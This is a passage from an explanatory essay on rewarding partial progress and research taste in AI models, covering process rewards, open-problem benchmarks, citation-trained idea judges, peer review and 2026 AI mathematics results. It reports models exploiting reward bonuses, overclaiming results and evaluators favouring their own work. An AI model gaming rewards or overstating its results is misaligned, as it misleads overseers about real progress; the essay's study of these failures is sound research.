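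Ai and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, MRT, which gives a bonus at each checkpoint equal to the final result minus the current chance of success. A model that goes straight from a 50% chance to the right answer gets 0.5. If it first drops to 10% and then recovers, it gets 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Adding up the changes in *V* would give 0.5 for both routes. When they trained a model with MRT, the share of steps that lowered its chance of success spiked late in training, as one would expect if the model was learning to exploit the bonus. With their own method, the share fell steadily.

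Their method beat GRPO by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points over five benchmarks, with answers 23% to 32% shorter. Some of the improvement may come from finishing more answers, since the model trained with GRPO tended to hit the length limit on hard problems and the new method largely eliminated this.

### Progress on problems nobody has solved

On an open problem, a grader has to decide what a lemma is worth without knowing whether it will lead to a solution. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 82 unsolved problems, 46 in mathematics and 36 in theoretical physics. Seven AI systems had up to 12 hours on each problem, without internet access. Four models then each reviewed all 574 submissions, producing 2,296 reviews.

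The evaluators marked each submission as solved, partial or unsolved, and divided partial results into three levels. A trivial result is an easy special case or a standard application. A nontrivial result removes part of the difficulty, for example by improving a bound. A breakthrough resolves a central obstacle.

The evaluators gave 2,095 partial verdicts (768 trivial, 1,252 nontrivial and 75 breakthroughs) and only 149 solved verdicts. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a breakthrough would have scored 0, the same as an easy special case.

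One problem concerns a formula by Linus Pauling that estimates the number of ways to put an arrow on every link of a network so that each node has as many arrows coming in as going out. The question is whether a measure of the formula's error shrinks to zero as the number of links per node grows, however large the network is. GPT-6-Astra proved that it does, and all four evaluators accepted the proof. Qwen3.8-Max proved it only for networks that are not too large compared with the number of links per node, and one evaluator rated this partial result nontrivial.

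The evaluators also recorded overclaiming, which means asserting more than the argument supports. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest rates any evaluator reported.

| System | Solved | Solved or substantive progress | Overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 14.0% | 84.5% | 0–10% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.0% | 63.1% | 4–9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 73.5% | 20–74% |
| Kimi-K3 | 6.1% | 74.1% | 40–73% |
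| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 62.8% | 16–72% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 63.7% | 30–93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.4% | 28.4% | 37–100% |

"Substantive" covers nontrivial results and breakthroughs. The overclaiming rates leave out undecided cases, and the 100% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash comes from only 18 submissions.

GPT-5.6-Sol is ahead of Kimi-K3 on solved problems but 11 points behind when substantive progress also counts. Its lead on solved problems comes from its own reviews. It accepted seven of its own solutions and three of Kimi-K3's, while Kimi-K3 accepted seven of its own and six of GPT-5.6-Sol's. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max both accepted five from each. Kimi-K3's lead on progress is more robust because it holds under all four evaluators, though it shrinks to about 5 points if only the reviews by GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max count.

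The evaluators disagreed considerably about what counts as progress. Among the same 574 submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol found substantive partial progress in 392 and Kimi-K3 in 268. But GPT-5.6-Sol accepted only 30 complete solutions, compared with Kimi-K3's 45, so it was not more lenient overall. They disagreed even more about overclaiming. Kimi-K3 reported it in 16% of GLM-5.3's submissions, while GLM-5.3 reported it in 72% of its own.

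Some unfinished work also looks better than it is. On a counting problem, Kimi-K3 checked its program against a separate brute-force calculation, and the results matched. But both used the same wrong convention, so the match didn't show that the results were correct. GPT-6-Astra made the most progress and rarely overclaimed, which shows that progress doesn't have to come with frequent overclaiming. However, no human expert reviewed the submissions, and Li and colleagues say expert review is necessary to establish whether the results are correct and new.

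### Asking the people who posed the problems

In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one model writes a proof and another criticises it. The first model also keeps a file of failed attempts and partial results. They ran the system on 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and the researchers who had posed the problems reviewed 21 of the outputs.

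The researchers judged five outputs to be complete solutions and two more to be promising but not fully checked. Eight contained useful partial progress, and four had no apparent errors but made little progress. In the other two, the system misread the problem and solved an easier version. Some researchers said that outputs had narrowed the search for future work.

No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed a solution. The two misreadings are more worrying for anyone who wants to reward progress, because a correct solution to an easier problem can look like a lot of progress on the original. The critic is unlikely to detect the error if it misreads the problem the same way the writer did.

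A critic that follows a proof through many drafts can also become too lenient. On one problem from the second round of First Proof, the critic that had seen earlier drafts accepted the proof seven times. A fresh critic rejected it every time, and the human referees agreed that it was incomplete.

### A scale for unfinished research

A single category of "partial progress" is too broad to train on, since it can include both a minor observation and a nearly finished proof. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, used a finer scale for six open problems, most of them about optimisation:

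| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant that a reviewer can confirm |
| 1–2 | Limited correct observations |
| 3–4 | A substantive partial result, with an essential part missing |
| 5–6 | The core result, with local gaps that the author could repair |
| 7 | A complete answer |

One problem was about computers that optimise a function together over a changing network. An answer that reproduced a known result about communication earned a 2. An almost complete new answer that left some details unresolved about how the method starts and what it outputs earned a 6.

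People and GPT-6-Astra separately scored three submissions for each problem. They gave the same score to 13 of the 18 submissions and never differed by more than a point. They agreed less when Miao and colleagues removed parts of their system and reran it on one problem. GPT-6-Astra scored four of the five cut-down versions higher than people did, two of them by two points.

Miao and colleagues also tested systems on 51 published theorems, where they could divide the known proofs into checkpoints and grade each claim from 0 to 4. Suppose a proof has four equally important parts. Finishing two parts and half-finishing all four would both earn 50 out of 100. They therefore also report the share of parts fully completed, which is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

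A proof-writing system called QED had a higher average score than direct prompting of the same underlying model (62.2 versus 59.3), but it completed fewer proofs (9 versus 11). Miao and colleagues cap a claim at 2 points if it depends on another claim with a serious gap, so that a long argument doesn't earn too much credit when its foundation is missing.

Graders also confuse partial proofs with complete ones. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, compared three models' verdicts with those of experts on 137 written proofs in number theory. The models agreed with the experts 66% of the time. In 5.6% of their verdicts, they passed a proof that the experts considered only partial. They made the same mistake in 19.7% of their verdicts on the code that accompanied the proofs.

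A more elaborate procedure, which ran the code and compared it with the written proof, reduced these figures to 3.9% and 9.2%. But it also made the models reject more of the correct written proofs, and their overall agreement with the experts on written proofs fell to 63%.

### Work that only looks like progress

The main danger in rewarding progress is that a model may learn to earn the reward without making progress. The model that split its reasoning into tiny steps did this, and MRT's bonus probably had a similar effect. In both cases, researchers found the loophole and made the reward harder to exploit. The accuracy gains over GRPO are modest and come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. But they are good evidence that partial credit can help, because researchers measured accuracy against an answer key, and a model couldn't raise that score just by writing more steps.

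The answer key also limits the damage during training. VPPO gives a correct opening half the reward of a success, and Ai and colleagues' method always ranks right solutions above wrong ones. This protection is much weaker on open problems because success is so rare. If developers used OpenProblemBench's verdicts as rewards, 91% of the rewards would be partial, and they would depend mostly on what the evaluator counts as progress. A model trained on GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts might learn different habits from one trained on Kimi-K3's. Li, Schmitt, Miao and their colleagues used their verdicts only to compare systems, so their results don't show how badly models would exploit the graders during training.

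A more cautious reward would give credit only for pieces that somebody can check completely, such as a proved lemma or special case, much as journals do. It would still give no credit for a promising strategy that has not yet produced a lemma.

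## Training a judge of promising ideas

A grader has nothing to check when a strategy has not yet produced a lemma. Developers could still reward the strategy if they had a model that predicted which ideas would matter. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to build such a model by training a judge to predict which of two papers other researchers had cited more. They then trained a second model to propose ideas that the judge rated highly.

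They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. The potential impact of a paper *p* is the expected number of citations it will ever receive:

$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t*. Nobody can observe that total, so in practice they use the citations each paper has received so far.

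### Learning to predict citations

Tong and colleagues made about 700,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv through 2024. Older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others, so both papers in a pair come from the same subfield and from around the same time. The more-cited paper must also lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A paper with 20 citations can therefore be paired with one that has 12, but a paper with 100 can't be paired with one that has 80. About 83% of the pairs come from physics and just over 4% from mathematics.

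The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and answers A or B. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise. Because a program can look up the answer, this is ordinary RLVR, and the judge is trained with GRPO. Only the answer key is unusual, since it is based on which paper other scientists cited more rather than on what is true.

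In one example, the judge compared two AI papers from July 2025, one about a training algorithm called GSPO and the other about generating synthetic training data. It correctly chose GSPO, partly because it predicted that optimisation algorithms would stay relevant longer, which is a sensible reason. But the GSPO abstract also reports that the algorithm had already helped improve Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The judge therefore had evidence of the idea's success, which researchers don't have when they use instinct to decide what to pursue.

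The citation gaps were wider in the test pairs than in the training pairs, with one paper leading the other by at least 32 citations and at least 50%. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first paper would score 0.

| Model | All fields, before training | All fields, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
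|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 62.2% | 83.7% | 61.5% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 66.3% | 80.6% | 70.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 60.3% | 75.3% | 65.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.0% | 72.1% | 10.7% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.7% | – | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.7% | – | 68.8% | – |

The smallest model's improvement is less impressive than it looks, because much of what it learned was to stop choosing papers by position. Its starting score of 7% was far below chance, so it must usually have picked the paper in the same position even when the two were swapped. The two largest models started well above chance, and their lead over Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence that citations can teach a model something about which papers other people will use.

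The skill carried over to later papers, though less strongly. On papers from 2025, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 62.3% to 74.1% and the 30-billion one from 71.6% to 78.2%. These results reveal almost nothing about mathematics, which supplied only nine of the 514 pairs. (A later version of the test has 104.)

Transfer between fields was uneven. When Tong and colleagues trained only on computer science, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on mathematics rose from 61.5% to 78.7%, but the 30-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 63.9%. On biology preprints, the 30-billion-parameter judge reached about 71%, while the 4-billion-parameter judge stayed below 60%.

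The judges also learned to predict which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, peer reviewers had scored higher. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.7%. The pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's submissions, so they were easier to judge than most choices an editor faces.

### Training a model to please the judge

For the second stage, Tong and colleagues used 4,000 highly cited papers from the first seven months of 2025. The model read a paper's title and abstract and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each in the form of a new title and abstract. The 4-billion-parameter judge compared every pair, 28 comparisons in all, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won:

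$$r_i = \frac{w_i}{G-1}$$

Here *G* is the number of ideas, 8, and *wᵢ* is the number of other ideas that idea *i* beat. If the judge ranks the eight ideas in a strict order, the rewards run from 1 down to 0, and GRPO turns them into advantages from +1.53 to −1.53. The model can therefore learn from a group in which a pass-or-fail verifier would have given every idea a zero. However, the average reward is always one half, and the best of eight worthless ideas gets the same reward as the best of eight brilliant ones.

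Tong and colleagues tested their trained 30-billion-parameter model by having GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two ideas would get more citations. The trained model's ideas beat those of its untrained version on 81.5% of seed papers, and on 83.0% of seed papers from later in 2025. They won 54.2% of the time on average against the three voting models' own ideas, but lost to Gemini 3 Pro's more often than they won.

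A control experiment used an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no training on citations, as the judge. The idea-writing model trained against it still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% on the later papers. So most of the improvement came from training against a language model's judgments, whether or not that model had learned from citations.

The voters were also language models. Their majority verdict was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but those papers were not written to please a similar judge, whereas models in training often learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. *IdeaScientist* (2026) cites evidence that language models used as judges of ideas can disagree with one another, prefer their own output and reward style. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the proposed ideas.

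Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a similar generator but compared its ideas with historical ones that had the same research goal. This is a somewhat better check because the historical ideas have real citation records, though the impact of the new ideas was still an estimate. Their trained model also did better than its starting point.

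### What citations measure

Researchers cite a paper because they used its method, because it comes from a famous laboratory, because everyone else in the area cites it, or occasionally because it is wrong. *SciImpact* (2026) treats citations as one of seven kinds of impact, alongside awards, patents, media coverage and the use of a project's code, datasets and models. *MIRAI* (2026) describes a PageRank-based alternative to raw citation counts that gives more weight to citations from influential papers, and says that a time-adjusted version captures long-term influence better.

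A busy area also produces more citations than an empty one. Pairing papers within a subfield reduces this problem, but a subfield can contain both a crowded topic and one that nobody has noticed yet. Citations would also have come too late to identify an idea like Galois's. His memoir would have had none in 1845, a year before Liouville published it.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark, tested whether models could predict citations from an idea alone. The researchers collected papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning. They filtered these down to 38 and ranked them by citation velocity, the rate at which each paper gathered citations over its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. Other models then compared the ideas two at a time, and the researchers turned their choices into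 a ranking.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the real ranking poorly. Asking which project to pursue instead of asking directly about citations made little difference, and longer summaries of the methods didn't help much. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the real one.

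These models are about a year old, and 38 papers on one narrow subject are a much harder test than lopsided pairs from across arXiv. But the missing results probably also explain part of the gap between scores on this benchmark and those reported by Tong and colleagues. If a judge needs an experiment's results to assess an idea, it is not much help in deciding whether to run the experiment.

The TastyBench researchers suspect that their measure, citation velocity, partly reflects who had enough computing power or prestigious co-authors. Every paper in the sample had also succeeded well enough to appear and collect at least 20 citations, so the benchmark can't test whether a model recognises an idea that won't work. No humans took the test, so people may be just as bad at it as the models.

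### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A more direct way to test an idea is to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea for improving how people prompt language models. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had already rated the ideas alone on the same 10-point scales.

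| Average score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind on all of them. The final differences are too small to be statistically significant with 43 projects, but the AI ideas' larger drops are significant.

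The reviewers of the bare ideas often wrote that a project would be exciting if the experiments worked. Mathematicians attach the same condition to quick opinions, and it hides the same weakness. One AI idea excited a reviewer because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out had to replace the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer counted this as a flaw. Si and colleagues found six such substitutions among the AI ideas and none among the human ones, but removing those six projects didn't change their conclusions.

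For training a judge, the individual scores are more discouraging than the averages. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting tended to lead to less exciting papers (a correlation of −0.32), though with only 24 ideas that could easily be chance. A reward based on the scores given before the work would have taught a model very little about the scores given after it.

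Noisy scores probably explain some of this. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that even experts judge ideas subjectively before anyone has carried them out. No prediction can correlate strongly with unstable scores. Feasibility may be easier to judge in advance. Experts rated proposals from *HARPA* (2025), a system that builds its ideas from earlier literature, as more feasible than a baseline system's, and an AI agent also carried them out successfully more often.

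Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read a new paper on language processing, proposed five small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold, and ranked them. The models proposed 415 experiments across seven papers. Other AI agents then attempted all of them and completed 412.

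Three models audited the results and judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models that proposed the experiments were less good at predicting which ones the auditors would judge this way. Their first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the first experiment the model wrote down worked about as well. The models' forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for forecasting the base rate. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the plans forecast about equally well.

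Kanke also had models rank experiments, whether or not the models had proposed them. Their first choices were less likely than a random pick to go beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. If developers used rankings like these as a reward, they would probably train models to propose the obvious next step. However, all of Kanke's labels come from language models, so the auditors may share this preference, and there is no human group for comparison.

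### What a judge inherits from human reviewers

Developers could instead train a judge on expert reviews, which usually arrive within months. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how consistent such reviews are by sending some submissions to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021, they disagreed on 23% of 882 papers. If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. In both years, running the process again would have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

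Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, followed the papers for years. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they reported that reviewers' scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones. The reviewers could apparently recognise a weak paper but not tell a good one from a great one, which is the distinction a judge of promising ideas most needs to learn.

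Inconsistency alone wouldn't ruin the training data. Errors from reviewers who are too harsh or too generous tend to cancel over thousands of papers, so a model could end up more reliable than any of the people it learned from, although preferences that most reviewers share would remain.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers each score 15 medical research proposals. They measured novelty by counting the pairs of a proposal's subject terms that had never appeared together in the literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own specialty. The scores don't show that the reviewers were wrong, since unusual projects may fail more often. But a judge trained on them would learn to score novel proposals lower, even those that would succeed.

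Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 papers submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. On the whole, the journals' judgements matched later citations, and papers with lower reviewer scores were cited less. Yet the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

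Missing all 14 is weak evidence of bad judgment, because the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions. If they had picked the same number of papers at random, they would have missed all 14 about 40% of the time. A fair conclusion is that they had some skill at sorting ordinary papers but showed no sign of being able to identify the very best. A judge trained on their decisions could score well on average and still miss the papers that mattered most.

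You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, put the problem into a formula. They treat a review score as a blend, in which a share *q* rests on evidence the reviewer has really checked and the rest on impressions such as polished writing or apparent technical depth. Let *r* be the variance of the errors in those impressions divided by the variance of papers' true value. The correlation between score and true value is then

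$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-q)^2 r}}$$

If *q* is 0.2 and the errors vary as much as the true values, the correlation is 0.78. If the errors have four times the variance, it falls to 0.53. A model that reproduced the scores perfectly would have the same correlation, and authors could then learn to produce whatever it scores highly. You et al. want AI to check evidence rather than predict scores. Their advice suits the second half of a journal's job better than the first, because a strategy without a proof has little evidence to check.

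Models may also bring biases their teachers don't have. When language models write reviews, they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviewers, according to work cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

### Theories that took decades to pay off

A judge could avoid some of these biases by learning from what eventually happened to an idea, but the outcome may not be known for a very long time. In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a good theory can take decades or centuries to be confirmed, and can look worse than its rivals in the meantime. He is responding to the many people who expect AI to excel at science because experiments make science verifiable.

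Patel's main example is Copernicus's model of 1543, which put the sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. He says it made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been correcting for centuries. It wasn't simpler either. Copernicus disliked one of Ptolemy's devices, an off-centre point around which a planet moves at a steady rate, and had to add extra circles to do without it.

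Copernicus did have one good argument, which was that a moving Earth naturally explains why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. His theory also implied that Venus should have phases like the moon's, which Galileo observed in 1610. But Tycho Brahe's rival system, in which the planets circle the sun and the sun circles the Earth, implied both the backward motion and the phases too. The direct evidence Patel cites against Brahe's system, a tiny yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars, did not come until 1838. Astronomers had made up their minds long before then, using a kind of judgement that Patel thinks nobody understands well enough to turn into a reward.

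In 1815 William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, however, has an atomic weight of about 35.5. Prout's followers suggested that the samples were impure, but no chemical reaction removed the supposed impurity, and better measurements gave 35.46. Almost a century later, scientists realised that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. A verifier that compared the hypothesis with the data would have rejected it throughout that period, with greater confidence each time the measurements improved.

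Stubbornness isn't reliably right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had calculated. When Mercury's orbit also drifted, astronomers tried the same explanation and looked for a planet they called Vulcan. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained the drift. Both times, astronomers reasoned the same way from the same theory, so a reward based on the outcome would have reinforced their instinct in the first case and penalized it in the second.

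Patel concludes that science needs many research programmes at once, each with people or AI systems stubborn enough to continue it when the evidence looks bad. Training usually works against this, because one reward applied to one model tends to make the model's attempts more alike. Developers could train several models with different rewards, but they would still have to decide how long to support a programme that kept failing.

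The examples have the same survivorship bias as the stories about Galois and Heegner, and the argument fits some parts of mathematics poorly. A proof assistant can confirm even a very strange theorem in minutes. But learning whether a definition or a conjecture was worth having takes decades, and in that respect mathematics is quite close to the Copernicus example. One reader of the essay suggested that the deeper problem is disagreement rather than slowness, because scientists argue about what the reward should be, while reinforcement learning needs somebody to fix it in advance.

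### A reviewer that finds out whether it was right

In *A Reward Signal for the Academy*, Kazeev is much more hopeful about using outcomes as a reward. Kazeev, who works on generating new crystals, agrees that rewards in research are few and come after long chains of decisions. But Kazeev thinks human reviewers are notoriously bad at judging significance partly because nobody tells them how their verdicts turned out, so a polite, enthusiastic reviewer with terrible judgement can review for an entire career without finding out.

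An AI reviewer could read every paper and grant proposal, follow what became of each one, and adjust its judgments. Tong and colleagues' judge is a crude version, with citations as the only outcome. Kazeev wants the reviewer to trace effects through to real-world uses, and expects a 10% improvement in how funders allocate grants to produce a compounding 10% acceleration in science. The compounding is optimistic because better allocation would keep accelerating science only if the extra discoveries also made later research faster.

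Kazeev is right that feedback is missing, and a model that learned from millions of outcomes could plausibly beat reviewers who learn from almost none. But the feedback would be incomplete. A proposal that nobody funds usually has no outcome, so a reviewer that wrongly rejected it would never learn of the mistake. Siler, Lee and Bero could count the medical journals' errors only because the rejected papers came out elsewhere. Approvals tend to look correct whether or not they were, because money attracts researchers to a topic and they cite one another.

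A funder could correct for this by funding a random sample of the proposals that the AI reviewer rated poorly and tracking the results. That would give the reviewer evidence about its rejections and sustain a few of the unpromising programmes that Patel wants to protect. The results could take a long time, though, since Prout's programme needed almost a century to be vindicated.

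## Whether models trained on checkable success show research judgement

Several famous questions in mathematics were settled within a few months of 2026, whereas Prout's followers waited almost a century for an answer. AI helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July and to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and in October OpenAI released manuscripts on hundreds of other problems. All this would be hard to explain if training on checkable success left models unable to have good ideas.

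These results can draw on several abilities, though. A system may find a proof or a counterexample after someone else has posed the question. In doing so, it may come up with an idea that is useful for other problems, as Kempe's chains were. Or it may recognise that a question is worth asking before anyone knows the answer. To tell which ability a result is evidence of, we need to know who chose the problem, where the main idea came from and what experts learned from the solution.

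### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move points. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that start close enough together never land in the same place. The conjecture was that, in this case, no two points anywhere land in the same place, and another polynomial map can undo the first.

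Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a very casual post on X that he had found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports. It is short enough to write out:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it remains open in two.

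Anyone who can multiply polynomials can check this counterexample, but finding it was much harder. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The Jacobian determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 coefficients that all need to cancel, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

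The post also gives a geometric explanation that mathematicians found after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) could have come from three different pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so the product doesn't determine the pair. But if the cubic changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, and somebody who knew which root belonged to the linear factor can still pick it out. Multiplication can therefore be reversed locally but not globally, which is the property a counterexample requires.

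The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, but these pairs of polynomials form a more complicated space. A particular slice of that space is equivalent to ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

People chose the problem. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map independently in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* and report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. The map is very good evidence that a model can find what it is asked to find. It is also fairly good evidence of a fruitful idea, since brute force would almost certainly have missed it, so it must have come from some insight into its structure. But the explanation that experts found useful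 came later, and we can't tell from the formula alone how much of that explanation Fable already had.

### Trying 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October release involved much less guidance. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, claiming solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 post *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the claimed solutions or progress cover about 9% of them.

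A single prompt gives a person little chance to supply the crucial idea, so these results are better evidence that the model can develop an argument by itself than results from a long collaboration would be. They are weak evidence that it can choose a problem, because the problems already existed and OpenAI had the resources to try all of them.

Suppose a mathematician were as good as the model at solving these problems but couldn't tell which ones were promising. She would have to try about eleven for each success. If each attempt took her a year, she would very much need an instinct for which to try. A company that can run 4,000 attempts at once doesn't need that instinct to get impressive results, so we can't tell from a long list of solved problems whether its model has it. OpenAI could test this fairly easily by having a model that has never seen the results rank the 4,000 problems by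 how likely they were to be solved, then comparing the ranking with what happened.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors found within a day. In *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. He recommends tools that check whether such code proves the stated theorem and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, an annotated guide to the November announcements, that nobody had yet run these tests on many of the October results.

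A valid formal proof may not validate the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examine an earlier OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They show that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem can still be right, but a mathematician who read the written proof to learn why it's true would be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

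### Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some that are easy to find, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since 1859 and had shown that a substantial share of the remaining zeros lie on that line.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that someone had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to make a serious attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians at the company checked the result and wrote a short note for experts, and Claude also produced a formal proof of the result.

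This is the clearest of these cases of finding a fruitful idea while pursuing another goal. A verifier that accepted only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have scored the whole effort 0.

According to Anthropic's account of the session, one person talked for 54 hours over three days with a model that acted as coordinator. The coordinator sent written briefs to other copies of the model and did almost no mathematics itself. Each brief gave a target, the objects to use and a list of earlier reports to read, and usually a forecast of the outcome.

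The coordinator also required a control case, a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the corresponding hypothesis is known to be false. If an argument would prove the hypothesis for that function too, it must contain a mistake. Mathematicians use checks like this to avoid wasting months on an attractive argument that can't work. Choosing such checks and deciding which approach to try next both count as research judgement in the Grothendieck case study's sense. But a person had set the overall goal and stayed in the conversation, so the session doesn't clearly show what the coordinator would have done alone.

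The successful attempt, in November, was also a collaboration. By his own account, Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem eventually. After he and Claude had combined two ideas in a simpler setting, he steered the work towards the corresponding case for prime numbers. Claude then went far beyond him, partly in areas of number theory that he doesn't know well. For instance, it astonished him by suggesting that constructions called theta lifts be linked into a chain whose length equals the square root of the size of the numbers involved.

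Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between these months of expert guidance and the single prompts that produced most of OpenAI's October results. Credit for a proof like this one is hard to divide. Alpöge set the goal and contributed part of the approach, but at least some of the decisive ideas seem to have come from Claude.

Experts have learned very little from the proof so far. Alpöge released his short note and the 17 million lines of Lean without a paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he put the length of the written draft at about 60,000 pages. A day after the release, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis. Their tools had matched the theorem to the library's existing statement, and several independently written checkers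 had accepted the proof.

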